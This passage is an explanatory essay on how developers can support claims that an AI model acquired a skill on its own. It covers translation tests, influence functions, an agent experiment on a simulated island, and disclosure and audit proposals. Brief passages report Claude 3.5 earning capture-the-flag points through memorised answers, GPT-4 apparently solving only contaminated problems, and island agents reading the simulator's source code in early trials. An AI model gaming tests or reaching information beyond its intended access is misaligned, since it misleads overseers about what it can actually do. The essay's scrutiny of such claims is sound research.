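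Besides explanations, the grammar includes over 1,000 Kalamang sentences with English translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated these examples from the explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text, and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

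| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The first row is the control that was missing from the claim about Circassian. It suggests that Gemini knew almost no Kalamang beforehand, since chrF++ gives a few points even for accidental matches. By contrast, Gemini already knew Nepali, and its score for translating from English into Nepali was almost the same without any material (42.5) as with a whole grammar book (42.6).

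The ability to translate Kalamang came mostly from the prompt, and mainly from the example sentences in it. Gemini translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It translated into Kalamang 3.6 points better with the whole book, but this gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers presented the examples with a word-by-word analysis. They attribute the remaining gap to vocabulary. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and a plain word list helped more than 81,000 words of explanation.

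Aycock and colleagues also trained a much smaller, conventional translation model on the book's example sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Gemini's ability to learn quickly from a small amount of material is impressive, but it learned from examples of the task, as translation programs normally do.

The explanations may still help with other tasks. When Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words in the wrong order, it did best when given both the examples and a structured list of the language's grammatical features.

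This kind of test costs little more than the long prompts it requires. But Aycock and colleagues used only 100 test sentences, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Gemini may also have seen Kalamang in training, because linguists had published a dictionary in 2020 and the grammar in 2022, before Google released the model. Its low score without the book makes it unlikely that Gemini had learned much from them, but even slight familiarity with the language could have made the book easier to use.

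Few skills are as isolated in training data as an obscure language, so some researchers create that isolation by training a model from scratch on text from before a certain date, which should exclude anything people invented later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918 and describes several similar models. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. If TypewriterLM could write a short computer program after seeing a few in the prompt, it could not have learned this from programs in its pretraining data. That data probably still contained relevant material, since people wrote about arithmetic, logic and step-by-step procedures long before 1913.

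It is hard to be sure that no later text got in. A library may list a scan under the book's original date even though the scan is of a modern edition with a new introduction. One check is to compare how well the model predicts text from before and after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. TypewriterLM needed 1.235 bits per byte for text from before its cut-off and 1.604 for later text, an increase of 30 percent.

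This does not by itself confirm that the model had not seen later text, because Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model with a cut-off in 2023, showed an increase of 42 percent at its own cut-off. Some texts are harder to predict than others, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840, stresses that such an increase should be compared with a control model's results. If a modern model predicts the later texts at least as well as the earlier ones, while the historical model does much worse on the later ones, the cut-off has probably held.

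Training a modern model further on old books would take less compute, but the model would keep what it had already learned from modern text, so *Lüshi-1840* does not count MonadGPT, which was trained this way, as having a cut-off. The models trained from scratch are small by current standards. The largest in the comparison by *A Language Model from 1913* has 13 billion parameters, so if one of them failed to learn a modern skill, its size or the limited supply of old text might be the reason. The bits-per-byte figures measure only how well a model predicts text, so they can show that a model is suitable for such a test but can't replace the test.

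### Tracing an answer back to documents

Suppose a model calculates the slope of a line correctly, and someone wants to know which training documents made that answer more likely. The exact method would be to retrain the model once without each document, which is impossible when there are millions. Influence functions are a way to estimate the result from the finished model. They give the change in the answer's probability that would follow if training had put slightly more weight on a document:

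influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

*f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and *L* is the model's loss on the document. ∇ stands for the rate at which each changes as the parameters change. *H* is the curvature of the loss on the whole training set. The greater the curvature, the less a single document can shift the parameters.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and raising it by one unit would raise *f* by 2 and lower the loss on the document by 3. If the curvature is 100, the influence is −2 × (1/100) × (−3), or 0.06. It is positive because training on the document raises the parameter, which also makes the answer more likely. If the curvature were 1,000, the document would move the parameter less and its influence would be 0.006.

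For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would be a table with 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, for example by treating the network's layers as independent and ignoring some of the parameters.

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required reasoning, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

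The researchers found the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Missing data doesn't explain this, because they found solutions to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

The documents that ranked high for reasoning questions tended to show how to do the calculation. One was JavaScript code that worked out the equation of a line from two points. For the larger model, documents that showed how to find a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar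 but needed no reasoning.

If this is right, critics and enthusiasts may both be mistaken to search the training data for the exact problem and its answer. Finding them does not show that the model copied the answer. If they are missing, the model still may not have worked out the method alone, because the data may contain that method in a computer program that shares none of the problem's words or numbers.

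There are several reasons for caution about the result:

- *The sample.* The 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, were only part of the pretraining data. The models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the high-ranked documents were clearly relevant and the sample did contain answers that ranked low.
- *Post-training.* The calculation left out post-training, although the answers came from models that had been through it. This omission would be much more serious for a model such as DeepSeek-R1.
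- *Noise.* For one reasoning question, the highest-ranked document had nothing to do with the subject.
- *Redundancy.* If 10,000 pages explain slopes equally well, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may have very little influence. Removing all of them could still destroy the skill.

Ruis and colleagues tested their method by retraining, but on a smaller scale. When they removed the most influential documents from a set of post-training examples and retrained the model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. They did not repeat this with the pretraining data, and they say such research can provide "evidence, and not proof".

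Using this method to rank all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so the researchers used a sample. The method also requires the model's parameters and training data, so only the developer could use it on most of the models that make the news.

### Comparing a system before and after its own experience

An AI system can also learn from what it does after training, and researchers can measure this by comparing the system with a fresh copy. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 13 AI agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island. Each agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 running in the company's programming assistant, with a simulated body and a folder for text files. It received written descriptions of its surroundings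 and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, including a tall column called the Spire. Nobody gave the agents a task. They built towers, arranged cubes into pictures, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and tested the island's physics. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared each agent's conversation, so only its files carried over.

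The researchers then gave each agent an hour for each of four tasks and compared the results with those of 13 fresh copies whose memory files were empty apart from instructions. The agents with experience did better on three tasks:

| Result | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Objects placed on the Spire, on average | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
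| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from below | 3 of 13 | more than half |

On the fourth task, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups did about equally well.

The model's parameters never changed, so any lasting difference had to be in the files. To confirm this, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique from an agent's notes and tested it again. The island had enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. One agent that had discovered this trick built six towers on average with its notes intact and two without the trick. Its scores on the other tasks did not change. Another agent had learned to throw while jumping, which sends a block much higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire.

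This test is much more precise than filtering pretraining data, because the researchers could read the notes and find every passage about a technique. It was also cheap, with model fees of about $8,000 for all the runs in the paper, including those with other models. But Cloos and colleagues edited the notes of only three agents, which they had selected. They ran each version five times per task, but those runs reused the same notes rather than new histories, so they don't show how often the result would hold for other agents.

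The comparison with fresh copies also has limits. One fresh copy discovered the trick with the rock during its test hour and went on to build five towers, so an agent can find the trick without 30 hours of experience. The experiment shows that experience helped, but it doesn't show that free exploration is better than assigned practice, because no group spent the 30 hours practising set tasks.

Some of the experience hurt the agents' performance. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the tests. Another had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers erased that note.

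The discovery that attracted the most attention was the jumping throw, which six agents found. The Polish technology magazine CHIP correctly reported that the island's designers had not known about it. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had written the effect into the simulator's code without the researchers asking for it, so it was not an accident of the simulation. A ball thrown by a moving person also picks up the person's speed in real life, so Claude's training data almost certainly covered the principle. The agents discovered that it also applied on the island. At least one of them tested this by predicting that a throw made while falling would rise less than a throw from the ground. It tried the throw and measured a peak of 8.07 units, compared with 8.77 from the ground.

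These agents taught themselves in the sense that they learned facts and techniques nobody had given them, by trying things out and recording the results. The island was new, so the training data could not have contained instructions for climbing its Spire. In the main experiment, the agents also had no access to the internet or to the source code that defined the world. This isolation was essential for the conclusion, because some agents in early trials without it read the code, and they would have looked up any technique they found there.

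Claude Opus 4.7 could already explore, run a comparison and write useful notes, so the agents did not teach themselves these skills. The researchers also encouraged them. One file told each agent that it was curious, easily bored and fond of learning, and another explained how to record techniques and separate tested facts from guesses. Five other agents had a shorter prompt and the note-keeping instructions, but not the first file. They took up a similar range of activities, so the description of a curious character was probably not necessary.

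The learning also took place in the system as a whole rather than in the model. Without the files, Claude Opus 4.7 has no more information about the island than it had before. If Anthropic trained a later model on the notes, that model might climb the Spire on its first attempt, and anyone who searched its training data would find the instructions.

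## What a reliable claim would have to report

The island experiment can support a claim that AI agents taught themselves a technique because Cloos and colleagues reported so much about it, from what the agents could look up to how fresh copies performed. Companies that announce an unexpected skill usually publish much less, although they hold the training data and could run most of the checks more easily than anyone else. A developer that wants others to rely on such a claim should publish these things with it:

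1. The exact model, with its identifier, the date of the test, and whether the public can use the same version.
2. The skill, defined by a particular test and a scoring rule.
3. Which of the five readings of "not trained to do it" the developer means. If it means that no one predicted the skill, it should add any forecast it wrote down before the test.
4. How it searched the training data, including synthetic data, and how much it found. Relevant material and worked examples of the task need separate counts.
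5. The post-training tasks that practised the skill or parts of it.
6. The number of attempts, including those with other prompts or other versions of the model, and how the developer chose the example it shows.
7. Controls, such as the same test without examples in the prompt, without tools, and on the base model with the prompt that suits it best.
8. Results on fresh items, with the number of items and the margin of error.
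9. Any ablation, with what the developer removed, the size of the models and the number of training runs. If it ran none, it should state that.

Most of this is easy to report, because a developer already knows which model it tested and software can log every attempt. Ablation takes much more work, but a developer that skips it can still make a useful claim, as long as it doesn't say what caused the skill.

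### Matching the wording to the evidence

| What the developer publishes | Strongest wording this permits |
|---|---|
| Only what its staff remember expecting | "We did not expect this." |
| A forecast, written before the test, that the result clearly missed | "This was outside what we had predicted." |
| One verified success, with the full prompt and the number of attempts | "The model has done this." |
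| Success rates on fresh items, with controls for the prompt and tools | "The model can do this on new problems, this often." |
| Records of how it chose each data source, and a full list of post-training tasks | "We did not set out to teach this." |
| A search of all training data, with counts and an estimate of what the search misses | "We found this many examples", or "We found none." |
| Repeated training runs without the examples, in which the skill survives | "The model does not need examples of the task to learn this." |
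| Repeated runs without everything that a published definition counts as relevant, in which the skill survives | "The model learned this without relevant data, as we define it." |

Evidence that supports the wording in one row often doesn't support the wording in another. For example, a missed forecast isn't evidence about what the training data contained. The wording in the last row probably can't be justified for a broad skill such as reasoning, because nobody could remove every text that contains reasoning and still have enough left to train a model. It is more realistic for an isolated skill, such as using a language with few speakers.

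The table leaves out "taught itself" because developers run both pretraining and post-training. The phrase is better reserved for systems that learn from their own trials after training, as the island agents did.

Suppose a company announces, "Nobody trained Heron 2 to read lute music. It taught itself." (The model, the claim and all the figures here are invented.) Lute players traditionally read tablature, a notation that shows where to put the fingers instead of which notes will sound. An acceptable version of the claim might read:

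> Heron 2 (the version of 3 March) can convert French lute tablature, typed as text, into modern note names. A lutenist wrote 200 short pieces for this test after we had stopped collecting training data, and we kept them private. With no examples in the prompt and no tools, the model got every note right in 124 of them on its first attempt (62 percent, give or take 7 points). The base model, with the best of five prompts, did so in 31. We searched all our training data with a program that finds about 85 percent of known pages of tablature. It found 3,100 pages, 240 of them with a transcription into modern notation. According to our records, nobody chose these pages to teach the skill. No post-training task used tablature, but about 6,000 used other musical notation. We made no forecast. We have not retrained the model without the 3,100 pages, so we do not know how much they contributed.

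After allowing for what the search missed, a reader can estimate that the data contained about 280 transcriptions. The reader can also see that the base model already had some of the skill and that practice with other notation may have improved it. Few newspapers will print the whole paragraph, so the company also needs a single sentence that is true when quoted alone, such as "Heron 2 can read lute tablature, which we did not set out to teach it."

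### What existing proposals cover

The closest existing proposal concerns test scores. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argues that any developer that publishes a score on a public test should either release its training data or report how much of the test was in it. The paper compares this to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their results. The developer would choose the tests and how to measure overlap, but would have to give a figure. Of the 30 developers whose main models the paper examined, nine met this standard, four because their training data was public and five because they had published an analysis.

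Zhang and colleagues checked only that a developer had reported something meaningful and described its method. They did not judge the method, and GPT-4 passed. Yet they also report that OpenAI had claimed there was no contamination in a set of competitive programming problems, and that GPT-4 was later found to solve ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the later ones may have been harder, but the gap is hard to explain without memorised answers. The accuracy of an overlap figure depends on the search that produced it, so a developer should also report how many known examples its search misses.

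Overlap with a test is also much narrower than exposure to a skill. Heron 2 could have seen thousands of other transcriptions without seeing any of the 200 test pieces. Zhang and colleagues write that they are really interested in how far a model generalises, and that researchers could extend the measurement to overlap in the task or the subject. They also warn that training has several stages and that even developers may not have good records of which data went into each.

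Another of their examples concerns whether a test measures the skill it is named for. Anthropic had claimed a "zero to one" moment in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, then found that Claude 3.5 could "solve" broken exercises by producing memorised answers. Broken exercises can't be solved by hacking, so those points measured memory. The biology test on which always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent had a related fault. A developer that defines a skill by a test therefore needs to check that a model can't earn the points without that skill, and adding a few impossible items is an easy way to do so.

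Zhang and colleagues do not ask developers to show what caused a skill. *Oversight of AI*, Margaret Mitchell's (2024) written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, comes closer. She wrote that the industry has no standard practice for measuring training data and no mature science of how a model's inputs affect its outputs. She called for controlled tests of which data leads to which behaviour, repeated as models get larger, and complained that developers of large language models had "all but forgotten" ablation. She also pointed out that when companies describe their "training data", they may mean only the data for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage. A company that had pretrained a model on 200 million tokens of Bengali could then truthfully claim that the model needed "no data" to translate the language, if it meant no fine-tuning data.

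Whether a model learns a skill depends on the model's size and the amount of relevant material in its training data, as well as on whether the material is there at all. This is a reason to ask developers for counts of that material instead of a yes or no. Mitchell went too far in the testimony by writing that researchers agree that if something is in the data, a model will be able to learn it. The 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM trained on Bengali text and translations of it, but could not translate Bengali at all.

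Proposals from 2026 deal mostly with the conduct of outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports OpenAI's position that companies and evaluators should agree on the scope of a test beforehand and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wants developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Such rules would help readers judge who checked a claim and how much they could see, but wouldn't require anyone to find out where a skill came from. The disclosure laws in the European Union and California cover training data, but the disclosures they require are too general to show the source of a single skill.

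### The Workado case

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to use the same tests and software to measure overlap. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others joined, and the researchers blame a lack of incentives. Consumer law could give developers an incentive, at least for some claims.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected to two claims that Workado, an American company, made to customers about its program for detecting text written by AI. Workado said the detector was "98 percent" accurate, which an official analysis in the Federal Register (2025) describes as a claim of more than 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. Workado also said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify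 academic writing.

Mitchell's point about stages of training may apply here too. If the detector was built on a general language model, that model had probably been pretrained on blog posts and Wikipedia. Workado's description could then have been true of pretraining but misleading about the later training to detect AI text.

The commission approved a final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may no longer make claims about the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. The news site CyberScoop reports that the company must also keep its test data and related documents, and write to its customers about the settlement. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing. CyberScoop interprets the order as requiring Workado to repeat its tests as new AI models appear. The same principle would stop a developer from using results for one version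 of a model to advertise the next.

Workado exaggerated how much relevant training its product had received, whereas a developer that claims its model taught itself a skill plays down the relevant training. Both claims are factual statements about training data that a company can check before publishing them. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing but will probably require information about both testing and training.

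The duty has limits. The order binds only Workado, and because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The law behind the order, section 5(a) of the FTC Act, prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and a statement generally counts as deceptive only if it matters to customers' decisions. An advertisement claiming that a program translates "all of Bengali" would be a natural target. Customers for a translation program probably care less about how it learned the language, so a false statement about that would make a weaker case. The case would be stronger if the company were selling the ability to learn without data, for example to a hospital with no suitable records to train on. Executives' remarks in interviews are harder to classify, and a senator's tweet or a journalist's narration is not advertising. The law could make developers more careful about what they promise customers,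 but it would not cover many of the best-known claims.

### Trade secrets, copyright and cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish their training data, but publishing a count reveals much less. Briakou and colleagues counted the Bengali translations in PaLM's training data without releasing the text. DeepSeek gave the number of reinforcement-learning tasks of each type, which informs readers but is of limited use to competitors. Mitchell makes a similar point about regulation. Transparency can mean publishing everything or showing details to a few trusted people under a confidentiality agreement, and she advises regulators not to let the problems of full publication distract them from the confidential option.

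The objection has more force for post-training. If a new set of practice tasks unexpectedly made a model much better at science, competitors would want to know which tasks. The company can protect that secret by announcing the skill and publishing the test results without saying where the skill came from. Secrecy becomes unreasonable only when the company asks the public to believe that no relevant training took place and keeps all the evidence confidential.

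Copyright is a more awkward problem, because even a count can help someone who wants to sue. When Zhang and colleagues looked for overlap between well-known tests and The Pile, a public training dataset, some of the matches were quotations from news articles, books and songs. A developer that published such results for its own data would be admitting that it had copied the text. Counting by type of material, such as "240 pages with transcriptions", carries less legal risk than naming publishers, but a claimant might still ask a court for the detailed records behind the number. A cautious lawyer may well advise a company not to count at all, in which case the company should avoid claims that depend on a count.

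The cost of the evidence depends on the claim. Repeated runs and controls cost little. Searching the whole training set requires building a large index or filtering all of the data, which a company that could afford to train on it can also afford. Retraining a leading model even once would cost too much to justify for a press release, so developers will usually have to settle for ablations on smaller models. Mitchell proposes public research grants for work on how data affects behaviour, which would spread the cost of experiments that benefit everyone.

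### Proving that something is absent

The last objection is that nobody can prove that a dataset of trillions of tokens contains no relevant material. This is correct, but a developer can put a limit on how much there might be. If a share *q* of the documents is relevant, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents includes none of them is:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*. If a developer checks a million random documents and finds no lute tablature, it can be fairly confident that no more than three documents in a million contain any. In a dataset of 5 billion documents, that could still be up to 15,000 documents, which could be plenty to learn from.

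Searching the whole dataset avoids this problem, but the search program may still miss relevant pages, and this becomes the main uncertainty. The developer can estimate how many it misses by planting examples. If the developer adds 200 pages of tablature to the data before the search and the program finds 170, the program misses about 15 percent of such pages. The estimate holds only for the kinds of page that someone thought to plant. The program might miss a scanned book whose tablature has turned into a jumble of letters and dashes, and it would miss any useful material that nobody recognised as relevant.

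Developers should therefore report absence as the result of a search ("we found none, with a method that finds 85 percent of known examples") rather than as a fact about the data. Critics who insist that the examples must have been somewhere in the data face the same limits, and their claim is often harder to refute because no search can rule it out completely.

### Letting an outside auditor query the data

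An auditor could check many claims without publishing any training text. The developer would state its claim and define the skill. The auditor would then choose the search terms, plant examples, run the search on the developer's computers and publish the counts. The auditor could also compare the number of tokens searched with the number in the training logs to make sure the developer had not left out a dataset.

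In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). As reported, neither the pledge nor the endorsement gives evaluators a right to search training data.

Anthropic has come closer to this than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It listed training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish and presented the evaluators' access as the alternative, which suggests that the evaluators will see at least some of that information. They would also be able to observe training and examine how Anthropic builds its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from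 going rogue*.

The reported limits don't settle whether METR can examine training data. Reuters wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to METR's six-person team. A shorter report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes much the same categories as grounds for redaction, which would mean that METR could see the material but not publish it. Neither list includes training data, so METR's staff may be able to look at it. But this is an inference, and being able to read some files doesn't mean being able to search trillions of tokens.

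OpenAI's arrangements were less advanced. In October it told the public that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, and CNBC reported that the level of access was not yet settled. The company had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the case matters for audits of training data because auditors need staff to explain which datasets exist and what each was for. If staff are afraid to talk, auditors can miss an entire dataset.

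Two reports that METR published on 5 November show the uses and limits of outside access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outside reader can therefore disagree in public with the company that supplied the private evidence, and an audit of a skill claim would require the ability to do so.

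The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the data METR received included test scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, but he did not mention training data. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators.

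A company could release a count of Bengali sentences much more easily than an explanation of what speeds up its research. It might well withhold a list of post-training tasks, as happened with METR's evidence. Evaluators also mainly assess risk, so they can't be expected to investigate lute tablature. They would have good reason to investigate the security skills of Claude Mythos Preview, because skills that arise from general training are harder to keep out of the next model than those that come from a particular set of exercises.

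In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a further weakness of confidential audits when discussing the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies make few structured claims that anyone could verify, and that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Claims about skills are easier to structure, because a developer can define the skill and state which interpretation of the claim it intends before the audit begins. The public also needs an auditor for only part of the evidence, because a company can publish its prompts, failed attempts and results on new test items without revealing anything about the training data. Anyone with access to the same model can then repeat the test.
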